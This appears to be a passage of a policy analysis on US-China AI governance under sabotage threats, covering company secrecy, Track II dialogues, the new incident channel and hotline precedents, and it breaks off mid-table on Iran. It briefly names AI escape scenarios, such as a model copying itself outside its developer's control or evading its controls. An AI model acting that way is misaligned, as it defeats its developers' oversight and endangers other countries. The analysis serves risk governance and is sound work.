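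Flyorov's reasoning could easily have led to a false conclusion here. A Chinese analyst who noticed in October that AI companies were saying nothing about codebreaking might have inferred that the American government had them working on it, when the government had asked them to stop. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. An unexplained gap in a company's releases may therefore mean that its government is holding a model back.

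Rules on selling shares can also affect what companies disclose. An American company preparing a public offering has to be careful about promotional statements, so its executives may say less in public for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals. It also has to tell investors about important risks. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and an amended filing in November, which rival governments could read, disclosed that the company had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

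Nobody involved in these cases seems to have given fear of sabotage as a reason. This is only weak evidence that it wasn't one, because a government that feared sabotage might not want to say so.

### What negotiators need to know

Two governments can limit AI development without telling each other how they train their models, because an inspector can count chips without seeing an algorithm. They will have much more trouble if either side can hide that a project exists, how big it is or what has gone wrong in it.

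| Withheld information | Example | Effect on negotiated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Research techniques that would help a competitor | Usually small, but larger if the agreement restricts research itself |
| Access to a dangerous model | Mythos 5.2 | Small, and both sides might agree to restrict such models |
| Existence of a project | A model like Model 2 that its developer never reported | Severe, because inspectors don't know that there is anything to inspect |
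| Scale | Training compute | Severe for any limit on the size of training runs |
| Safety record | Accidents, or signs that AI is speeding up its own development | Severe for any limit that depends on warning signs |

Outsiders' estimates of training compute can be far off. In *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analyst who could find no reliable figures guessed from Anthropic's total supply of compute that a Mythos model had taken about 10^27 operations to train. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations and that public estimates had typically been too high. His statement may not apply to Mythos, but a tenfold error would be serious under an agreement like MIRI's draft, which forbids training runs only 100 times larger than those it allows without approval.

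Anthropic's August risk report shows that a company's safety record can look different to insiders than to the public. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. If a treaty had required a slowdown at that threshold, the two countries could have argued over whether it applied, and the public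 report would not have settled the matter.

The arrangement with METR also suggests how secrecy and verification could coexist. The evaluators saw extensive private evidence, published a conclusion, and were free to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether their findings depended on it. Readers knew that important evidence was missing, which they usually can't know about a company's own report. This arrangement resembles the AI inspector that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose. But China would have little reason to trust METR, because it is an American organization that works with the company's permission. A joint American and Chinese team with the same access to one laboratory in each country would be a much better sign for negotiated limits, even if it published less than METR did.

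Some limits on AI would not work if research methods stayed secret. Inspectors could not enforce the research bans in MIRI's draft without knowing something about what researchers were doing. If both sides hide improvements in their algorithms, neither can tell whether a limit on training runs is still low enough.

Restraint does not work as a signal if nobody can see it. If American companies did pause their cryptography research in the summer of 2026, China could not have treated the pause as a concession, because the pause was supposed to be secret. The administration may have had good reasons for the secrecy, since an announcement would have revealed to other countries that the research was promising. The same problem could arise whenever a government quietly stops a dangerous line of AI research.

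### How much to infer from secrecy

More secrecy is weak evidence of whether threats are helping or harming, because competition and fear of theft make it likely either way. Both were growing before 2025. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 25% chance that threats are helping, a 25% chance that they are harming and a 50% chance that they have no effect. If the observer expects more secrecy with a probability of 60% in the first case, 90% in the second and 80% in the third, seeing it would change the estimates only to about 19%, 29% and 52%. Secrecy about information that a saboteur needs would be more informative. For example, companies might stop publishing the locations and power supplies of their data centers while continuing to publish research.

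Some of these measures also show changes sooner than others. A government can impose travel controls within weeks, and journalists may hear of them soon afterwards. Anthropic's August risk report described the situation as of July 15. The transparency index is published once a year, and its December 2025 edition rated DeepSeek-R1, which was released that January. The cryptography findings stayed secret for months, even though several companies and at least two government offices knew about them.

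Observers could list, with dates, the disclosures that each major developer has promised or regularly made, and then check which ones fail to appear. It would be harder to dispute that a risk report is missing than that a company's papers have gradually become less detailed. The list would not cover projects that nobody had disclosed.

Openness is also fairly easy to fake. A government with a secret project could encourage its companies to keep publishing harmless papers and releasing the weights of older models. Flyorov would have learned less if American journals had continued to print minor articles on fission. Travel controls are harder to hide because they affect many people, including families who have to cancel plans.

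If a government withdrew its threats against AI projects and its rival then reopened laboratories to visitors or let researchers travel again, the threats were probably part of the reason for the secrecy. Similarly, the US Army had cited a war as its reason for restricting scientific publishing, and it began to relax the restrictions within a year of the war's end.

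## Unofficial dialogues and their interruption

Some of the founders and researchers who now need permission to leave China are the kind of people American experts would want to meet in Track II talks. Participants in these talks are mostly scholars, scientists, company staff and former officials. They speak for themselves, so nothing they agree binds a government. Track 1.5 talks, as IAPS uses the term, are also unofficial but include some serving officials. One such meeting took place in Beijing on August 25, 2026. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), representatives of Chinese government agencies met a group of Americans that included the Asia Society, with AI on the agenda.

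A government can show displeasure with Track 1.5 talks by keeping its officials at home. With Track II talks it has to act less directly, for example by refusing a visa or telling a university that a trip would be unwelcome, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

### How ideas reach governments

R. David Edelman, a former US official, has taken part in a Track II dialogue on AI for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman explains that participants explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". Serving officials seldom have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study, so outsiders do this work and officials take what they find useful. A Chinese engineer could tell an American engineer which parts of a data center foreign inspectors might enter without either government having offered anything.

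Some participants in unofficial dialogues report to officials in person, while others publish their advice. In October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American nonprofit, took part in off-the-record security talks in Guizhou and also arranged meetings with senior Chinese officials. That same month, a Track II group on the digital economy met in Beijing and issued a consensus agreement, which the committee released with the delegates' names and their recommendations to both governments (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025).

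Sometimes the same person is involved in both unofficial dialogues and official institutions. The computer scientist Andrew Yao helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he is also among the leaders of China's AI safety institute.

Chinese participants probably follow their government's cues more closely than American ones do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in October 2026 that a "green light from the top" matters a great deal on the Chinese side, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Chan was explaining the value of official talks, but his point should also apply to a Chinese professor at a state university. If so, a Chinese withdrawal from unofficial (Track II) talks would be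 better evidence of Beijing's attitude than an American withdrawal would be of Washington's.

### Pugwash and the Dartmouth Conference

The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash at an industrialist's expense. The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) to them.

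At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, unmanned seismic stations that could detect secret nuclear tests without many foreign inspectors. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil, along with two or three inspections a year. He thought American representatives had indicated this would be enough. Washington wanted at least seven inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests, so it required no stations or inspections.

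Khrushchev complained about the episode to Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who had started the Dartmouth Conference, another series of meetings between private Americans and Soviets. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept inspections, then looked foolish when the Americans asked for more. Informal conversations can help negotiators by suggesting what the other side might accept, but they can also mislead them.

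Pugwash had a slower influence on missile defense. At one of its meetings in 1964, American scientists argued that missile defenses would speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues mostly disagreed, and the Soviet premier was still defending such systems in 1967. The two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defenses in 1972. In his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that the scientists helped to change Soviet minds. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to want a limit, including the high cost of missile defense and the American lead in the technology, so it is hard to say how much the meetings mattered.

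These dialogues often continued through crises. The third Dartmouth Conference was meeting in Massachusetts in October 1962 when the Cuban missile crisis became public, and the participants decided to continue. Pugwash met in France in September 1968, weeks after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. But Dartmouth held no full conference between 1964 and 1969, during the escalation of the Vietnam War.

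The superpowers signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, in the middle of that gap. In the early 1980s, by contrast, Dartmouth groups kept meeting while official arms control talks broke down. These are only two cases, but they suggest that whether a dialogue is meeting is a poor guide to whether governments are about to agree on anything. Much of the evidence that the meetings had influence comes from people who attended them. They knew what happened at them, but they also had reason to remember the ideas that governments adopted better than the ones they didn't.

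### The current AI dialogues

Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) names two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, as the dialogue's funders. Private funding lets a dialogue survive a change of government, as this one has twice in Washington, but it also means a dialogue can end because a donor loses interest.

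The participants meet in third countries. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, has led the American delegation, according to Brookings (2025). More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026). The center reported more than 30 attendees at each of the tenth, eleventh and thirteenth rounds in earlier announcements.

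IDAIS is broader, with members from several Western countries as well as China. Yao founded it in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, and each meeting ends with a public statement. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes the fifth meeting, which the Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative organized at the Royal Society in London.

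| Dialogue | Date and place | Published subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua, tenth round | June 2024, Bali | AI terms, scenarios, cooperation on governance |
| IDAIS, third meeting | September 2024, Venice | Emergency preparedness, safety assurance, research on verification |
| Brookings-Tsinghua, eleventh round | October 2024, Venice | Advanced AI risks, among others |
| IDAIS, fourth meeting | July 2025, Shanghai | AI systems that deceive people |
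| Brookings-Tsinghua, thirteenth round | November 2025, Dubai | Ranking AI risks, loss of control |
| Brookings-Tsinghua, fourteenth round | February 2026, Munich | Loss of control, misuse by non-state groups, nuclear and biological risks |
| IDAIS, fifth meeting | April 2026, London | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state groups |

The published subjects of these talks have, if anything, moved away from red lines, inspections and assurances, the opposite of what would be expected if threats of sabotage were helping. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice, called for research into independent verification of safety claims. The London statement calls on leading countries to build their own capacity to test models and to share information about cyber threats, which requires much less access to each other's projects than verification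 would.

This doesn't show that the threats did harm either. The London scientists expected non-state groups with few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, so they had an urgent reason to discuss cyberattacks. Terrorists are also easier to discuss than each other's governments. In May, the US treasury secretary described the aim of official talks in similar terms. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai observed in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) that this moved attention from rivalry between the two states to a threat they share.

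If Track II participants endorse a red line in the future, an observer could also wrongly credit MAIM's threats. According to Noema, the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing proposed prohibiting AI systems that can autonomously improve themselves. That proposal overlaps with the intelligence recursion that MAIM is supposed to deter, and the scientists made it a year before MAIM appeared.

The latest rounds in the table took place before public talk of striking Chinese data centers spread in late August 2026, so they can't reflect reactions to that talk. They may reflect reactions to the original 2025 proposal.

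The Brookings-Tsinghua group has spent much of its time defining terms, which matters because two governments that mean different things by "loss of control" can't verify a promise to prevent it. Each side has published three reports on AI terms, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). American and Chinese members also wrote a joint piece on military AI, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson et al.). Tech Policy Press credits the dialogue with helping to prepare the official AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

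### Reading a gap

The group held fourteen rounds between October 2019 and February 2026, averaging about one every six months. It planned a round in Munich for February 2025 and held the next in Dubai that November, a gap of nine months if the Munich round took place as planned. MAIM appeared in March, early in that gap, but a new American administration had also just taken office and a trade war was under way. Neither institution seems to have given a reason for the gap.

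The February 2026 round seems to be the latest that either has announced. If so, by early December almost ten months had passed without another. Tsinghua posted notices of the four rounds in the table 4 to 19 days after they ended, so publication delays would hide only a very recent meeting. The talk of strikes might explain the gap, but so might the AI dialogue that the two governments set up during 2026. The experts may have been busy advising on it, in which case the gap would be good news. Some contact continued into the summer, when Edelman and the Tsinghua center's deputy director, Xiao Qian, appeared on stage together in Geneva.

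A move online is another possible sign of trouble, but the virtual dialogue between Tsinghua and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is hardly evidence of a downgrade. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025) reports that participants attended this Track II meeting virtually on April 3, 2025. The United States had announced sweeping tariffs the day before, which was too late for the organizers to rearrange the meeting in response, and they may have chosen video calls because they are cheap.

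Organizers announce the meetings they hold but have little reason to publicize cancellations, which would be more informative. A scholar who could not get a visa may also keep quiet in the hope of getting one next time. The public record therefore probably understates interruptions, and outsiders can't tell by how much. Some meetings that do take place are not announced either. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* revealed that staff from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva the previous July and October.

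### Why talks continue

Unofficial talks may multiply because official ones have stalled. In the two years after the Geneva meeting, the governments held no second round, while the Beijing organization Concordia AI counted 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West, according to the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel. An observer counting meetings would have seen healthy activity while the governments were not talking about AI safety.

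Unofficial dialogues may also continue because they carry little risk for governments. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, someone who worked on the issue for the Biden administration recalls that Beijing was at first uninterested in official AI talks but came to see "little downside". Kimmel notes that either government may want to talk without acting, because talks make it look responsible or delay binding rules. These reasons should apply even more to Track II, where a government risks even less.

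One side may join a dialogue mainly to learn about the other. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, argued in July 2026 that talks with Chinese officials show the United States where China's AI is going. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) quotes her asking why Washington would cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A government planning sabotage would want to keep talks going for the same reason. Chinese experts who read such remarks have a reason to say less about how their data centers work, but a discussion of inspections would require those details.

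Participants' optimism is not a reliable measure either. Kimmel asked six people involved in Track II or AI safety work and seven former US officials to rate twelve topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought the topics valuable. The former officials gave only two, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software, a better than even chance of meaningful progress, while the first group was more hopeful about almost every topic. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts. Still, we should expect some bias of this kind, because people who doubt that dialogue works probably don't spend years taking part in it.

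### Chinese experts and MAIM

Public accounts of these dialogues don't appear to record anyone bringing up threats to sabotage AI projects. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because the discussions are private and the announcements list only broad themes. A detailed Chinese reply to MAIM is also hard to find. MIRI's July 2026 memo collects Chinese statements on AI governance, and none addresses MAIM, but MIRI was looking for signs of willingness to cooperate and would probably have left out an angry rebuttal. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) gathers expert views from around the May summit, and none of them mentions MAIM.

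Chinese experts' writings on related subjects give some idea of how they might respond. Several share the fear behind MAIM. Yi Zeng, another leader of China's AI safety institute, has said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, and Yao has warned of "existential risks".

China's leaders may be less convinced of the premise, set out by IAPS, that China would lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu describes a Chinese approach that treats the abilities associated with AGI as infrastructure to spread through the economy. A government that thinks this way might see no reason to sabotage an American project, and might suspect that an American red line around AGI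 was a pretext for holding back Chinese industry. However, Lu is describing published policy, and China's leaders may privately worry more about superintelligence.

Xiao warns in her chapter that governments may find it hard to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack, which could be destabilizing in a crisis. A government that expected deniable sabotage would have to consider whether each failed training run was an attack, even when the cause was a bug.

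Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants exchanges about safety incidents and model testing to be reciprocal. In Concordia AI's account, she says China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk assessments or compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. Inspections that Washington demanded under threat of sabotage would seem to be a clear example of what she rejects. But she objects to one-sided terms, so her position leaves room for inspections that both countries accept.

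American rules from January 2026 require certain chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reports that this increased Chinese concerns about tampering and backdoors. Such measures would be one way to carry out the sabotage that MAIM describes. Chinese defense scholars also worry more generally that AI will speed up military escalation, according to Lawfare.

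Trade restrictions nevertheless seem to be the more immediate complaint. On September 3, a week after the CNAS report that prompted the talk of strikes, Xiao (2026) set out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* what official talks would need. In the Chinese version from Tsinghua CISS, she describes the main obstacles as more political than technical and asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions before the talks. This is one scholar's list of conditions, but we would expect it if existing penalties mattered more to Chinese participants than a think tank's discussion of sabotage.

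### Better measures than "continues" or "stops"

Five details would reveal more about a dialogue than the fact that it met.

| Measure | What would be encouraging | Who can see it | Recent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Engineers who train or test large models attend repeatedly | Participants, and others if organizers publish names | Companies take part in some talks |
| Drafts exchanged | Both sides edit one text between meetings | Participants, and possibly intelligence agencies | Three reports on terms from each side of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue |
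| Verification | A session on counting chips or inspecting a site | Anyone, if the announcement is specific | In the IDAIS statement of 2024 but not that of 2026 |
| Visas and exit permits | Experts on sensitive subjects can travel in time | Applicants and the two governments | Mostly private |
| Joint texts | Named people from both countries sign specific proposals | Anyone | IDAIS statement, April 2026 |

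The first measure needs care because technical experts are useful only if somebody with authority listens to them. At the official Geneva meeting in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation and that China has a similar problem. An encouraging sign would be a Track II delegation that includes both an engineer and a former official who can still get a meeting with the relevant minister. Industry has at least some place in these talks, since Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) presents an Alibaba researcher as one of several guests with long Track II experience.

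Verification may also be missing for practical reasons. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the October Brookings event that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua lists verification among the difficulties in talks about AI and nuclear weapons.

Visas are less informative when the dialogue meets in a third country, because neither government has to let the other's participants in. Chinese experts may still need permission to leave, so it would help to know who accepted an invitation and then did not attend.

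An invented example shows how much these measures could add. It uses the same starting estimates as before (25% that threats help, 25% that they harm and 50% that they have no effect).

| | Threats help | Threats harm | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next meeting goes ahead | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Estimate if it goes ahead | 26% | 23% | 51% |
| Estimate if the organizers cancel it | 17% | 50% | 33% |
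| Chance of a joint draft on inspections within a year | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| Estimate if a draft appears | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Estimate if none appears | 22% | 27% | 51% |

A cancelled meeting or a joint draft on inspections would considerably change estimates of the prospects for negotiated limits, but both are rare, and outsiders may never hear of a cancellation. A meeting that goes ahead provides almost no evidence. Organizers could partly fix this lack of evidence, without revealing what anyone said, by publishing each year how many meetings they planned and held, how many invited experts could not get a visa or an exit permit, and how many attendees work directly on AI systems.

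## Official talks, hotlines and the disclosure of incidents

Official talks leave a clearer public record than unofficial ones because governments usually announce official talks, and a government that suspends them in protest wants people to notice. Outsiders find it much harder to learn what two governments tell each other over a private line.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, for the first talks on AI between their governments. They issued no joint statement. The American side said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American technology restrictions.

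According to both governments, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required little change from either country, since neither had announced any plan to let AI make that decision and the United States had already made the same commitment on its own in 2022. Neither government said how the other could check that it was keeping the commitment.

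Both events came before the MAIM proposal of March 2025. After Geneva, official AI talks lapsed for 28 months, until September 2026. The lapse was already ten months old when MAIM was proposed, so threats of sabotage can't explain why it began.

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. The leaders agreed to create a Board of Trade, but it seemed to leave out AI and advanced chips, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Still, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes six months of mutual de-escalation after the confrontations of spring 2025. This improvement in relations would have made an AI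 agreement more likely regardless of what strategists were writing about sabotage.

On September 20, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the meeting. They far outranked the officials who had met in Geneva, but both are responsible for economic policy.

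The American and Chinese governments announced the results on September 25 and 26. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Each describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

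The two sides also use different names for the technology. The White House said both had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI. This could affect decisions about whether to send a warning, because an official could argue that a failure in a mediocre model was an AI incident but not a superintelligence incident.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue with China must not drift towards "global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Xi said the two countries should not guard against each other and could continue the dialogue, according to Xinhua's account of the September talks. None of the three mentioned threats to sabotage AI projects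 in these statements.

### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Chinese broadcaster Phoenix understood him to mean that the United States still hoped to build the channel with China (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026).

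Neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on November 19 as the promised exchange. The September texts did not specify participants or topics, so almost any contact could satisfy them.

After the leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for better communication about AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not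 mention an agreement on military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's account, that account is evidence only of what Washington thinks the leaders agreed.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider deal on AI safety. The phrase "minimum guardrails" doesn't appear in Xinhua's account or in Bessent's reported remarks. BigGo Finance also reports that the leaders agreed to maintain their trade truce, but a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne suggests that they would leave that decision until their next meeting. The guardrails should therefore count as unconfirmed.

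The next meeting is due in Miami in mid-December. Xinhua also reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for what they call "strategic stability". A plan that names the offices responsible for the incident channel would be better evidence of progress than another statement about human control.

### What an incident channel needs

The hotline between Washington and Moscow shows why a channel needs a threshold for sending messages, named people at each end to receive them, somebody with the authority to answer, and regular tests.

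During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The American and Soviet governments agreed the following June to set up a direct line, and opened it that August. They chose a teletype link because written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech through an interpreter. Operators tested it every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones.

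| Requirement | Moscow hotline, 1963 | AI incident channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Time of emergency", which the leaders could interpret | No public definition of an incident |
| Contacts | Operators on duty around the clock in both capitals | No public statement of who will staff it |
| Tests | Hourly | None announced |
| Authority to answer | Each government had to deliver messages promptly to its leader | No public statement of what follows an alert |

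The gaps in the last column have persisted since September. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that month that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel. There is no public evidence that anyone has used it.

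This is not yet a bad sign, because the White House announced only an agreement in principle on the AI channel in September. The Moscow hotline opened 71 days after the two governments signed the 1963 agreement, and the AI channel reached 71 days on December 5, but the 1963 agreement already included technical details such as the cable route. A closer precedent is the cybercrime hotline that the United States and China agreed to in September 2015, which opened eleven months later. The governments may also have settled details without publishing them.

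Even a well-tested hotline can fail if messages don't get from the terminal to the people who need them. When war broke out in the Middle East in June 1967, the Soviet premier used the hotline in a crisis for the first time. Robert McNamara, then US defense secretary, later recalled being surprised to learn that the line ended in the Pentagon and that nobody had arranged to extend it to the White House. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible missile. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

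The Moscow hotline worked without a precise threshold because the leaders decided when to use it. A channel for reporting incidents needs one, because the first person to learn of an incident will usually be an engineer or junior official with reasons to keep quiet. The Soviet Union did not acknowledge the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation two days later. A treaty adopted in September 1986 requires governments to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross a border and affect another country's safety. An AI channel could cover, for example, any model that copies itself outside its developer's control, or an AI-driven attack on another country's power grid.

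The secret codebreaking research of 2026 shows how difficult it could be to set a threshold for reporting incidents. Encryption weaknesses endanger China's networks as well as America's, but discovering one doesn't count as an accident, and American officials were worried that China would steal the results. The two governments could easily disagree about whether such a discovery should be reported.

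### What a report would give away

Bessent described warnings about incidents involving the sender's own models, according to EconoTimes. Sending such a warning reveals a weakness to the other side, and some weaknesses are especially useful to a saboteur.

| Incident | Could the other side learn of it anyway? | What a saboteur would learn from a report |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven cyberattack spreads abroad | Yes, from the victims | Little |
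| Criminals steal a dangerous model | Perhaps only once they use it | That the developer's security is poor |
| A model evades its developer's controls | Probably not | How capable the model is and how the controls failed |
| A training site fails for unknown reasons | Perhaps, through spying | Whether an act of sabotage worked |

If threats of sabotage are discouraging disclosure, warnings about the incidents lower in the table should disappear first. A government could keep reporting cyberattacks that everybody had already noticed while hiding every failure at its own laboratories, and the total number of warnings would still look healthy. The governments could learn more by counting each kind of warning separately, but secrecy would usually prevent outsiders from doing the same.

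Deniable sabotage would also make the channel less useful for asking about incidents. Suppose a Chinese training run fails and Beijing asks Washington whether the United States was responsible. A government that wants to keep deniable sabotage as an option would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty, so Beijing could learn nothing from the denial.

During the 1967 crisis, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to investigate. His explanation was more credible because Soviet ships were following the American fleet and their crews could check it. An AI incident report would similarly be more credible if it included something that the recipient could check, such as computer code from the attack.

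### How often official contacts stop

The American and Chinese governments have often stopped talking for reasons unrelated to AI. The record before 2025 gives a rough base rate.

China broke off several contacts with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It canceled calls between regional military commanders and two sets of military talks, and suspended cooperation on climate change and on fighting several kinds of crime. The two countries resumed climate talks about three months later, but their regional commanders did not speak until September 2024.

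In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with China's defense minister. The equipment for the call was in place, but China declined, and its defense ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Kurt Campbell, an American official, had already complained in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room.

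In July 2024, China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, eight months earlier. Four months after the suspension, with no arms control talks under way, their leaders still reached a modest agreement on one nuclear question in the Lima statement.

These are three interruptions in the four years from 2021 to 2024, or 0.75 a year. If interruptions happened independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year would be 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%. This estimate is rough because the count leaves out smaller interruptions and American ones, such as when the secretary of state postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon, and because the period was unusually tense. In 2026, by contrast, the two presidents planned four meetings, which Bessent called unprecedented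 (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). Still, it would not be surprising if some official contact stopped in 2027 even though nobody had threatened a data center.

When a government suspends talks, which ones it suspends can help identify the cause. A government angry about Taiwan would probably suspend military talks first, as China did in 2022. If it closed only the AI channel, soon after an American official had threatened AI projects, the threat would be a much more likely cause. Military contacts are a useful comparison because they are developing at the same time. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

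Trade disputes could easily confuse this comparison. The AI dialogue began within the trade talks, under the same two officials, so a quarrel over tariffs could stop it even if both governments were satisfied with the AI discussions. Giving the incident channel its own staff would make it more durable and any interruption easier to interpret.

### Iran after the bombing

Iran's nuclear program shows that carrying out a threat can affect disclosure, and that a threat and an attack can have opposite effects on negotiations.

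In March 2025, Trump proposed nuclear talks to Iran's leader and threatened military action if they failed. The two governments began talks in April and held five rounds. The threat probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, though Iran also wanted relief from sanctions and its regional allies had grown weaker. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, two days before the planned sixth round. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22, including the underground plant at Fordow.

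Iran then restricted inspections by the IAEA, the United Nations nuclear watchdog.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
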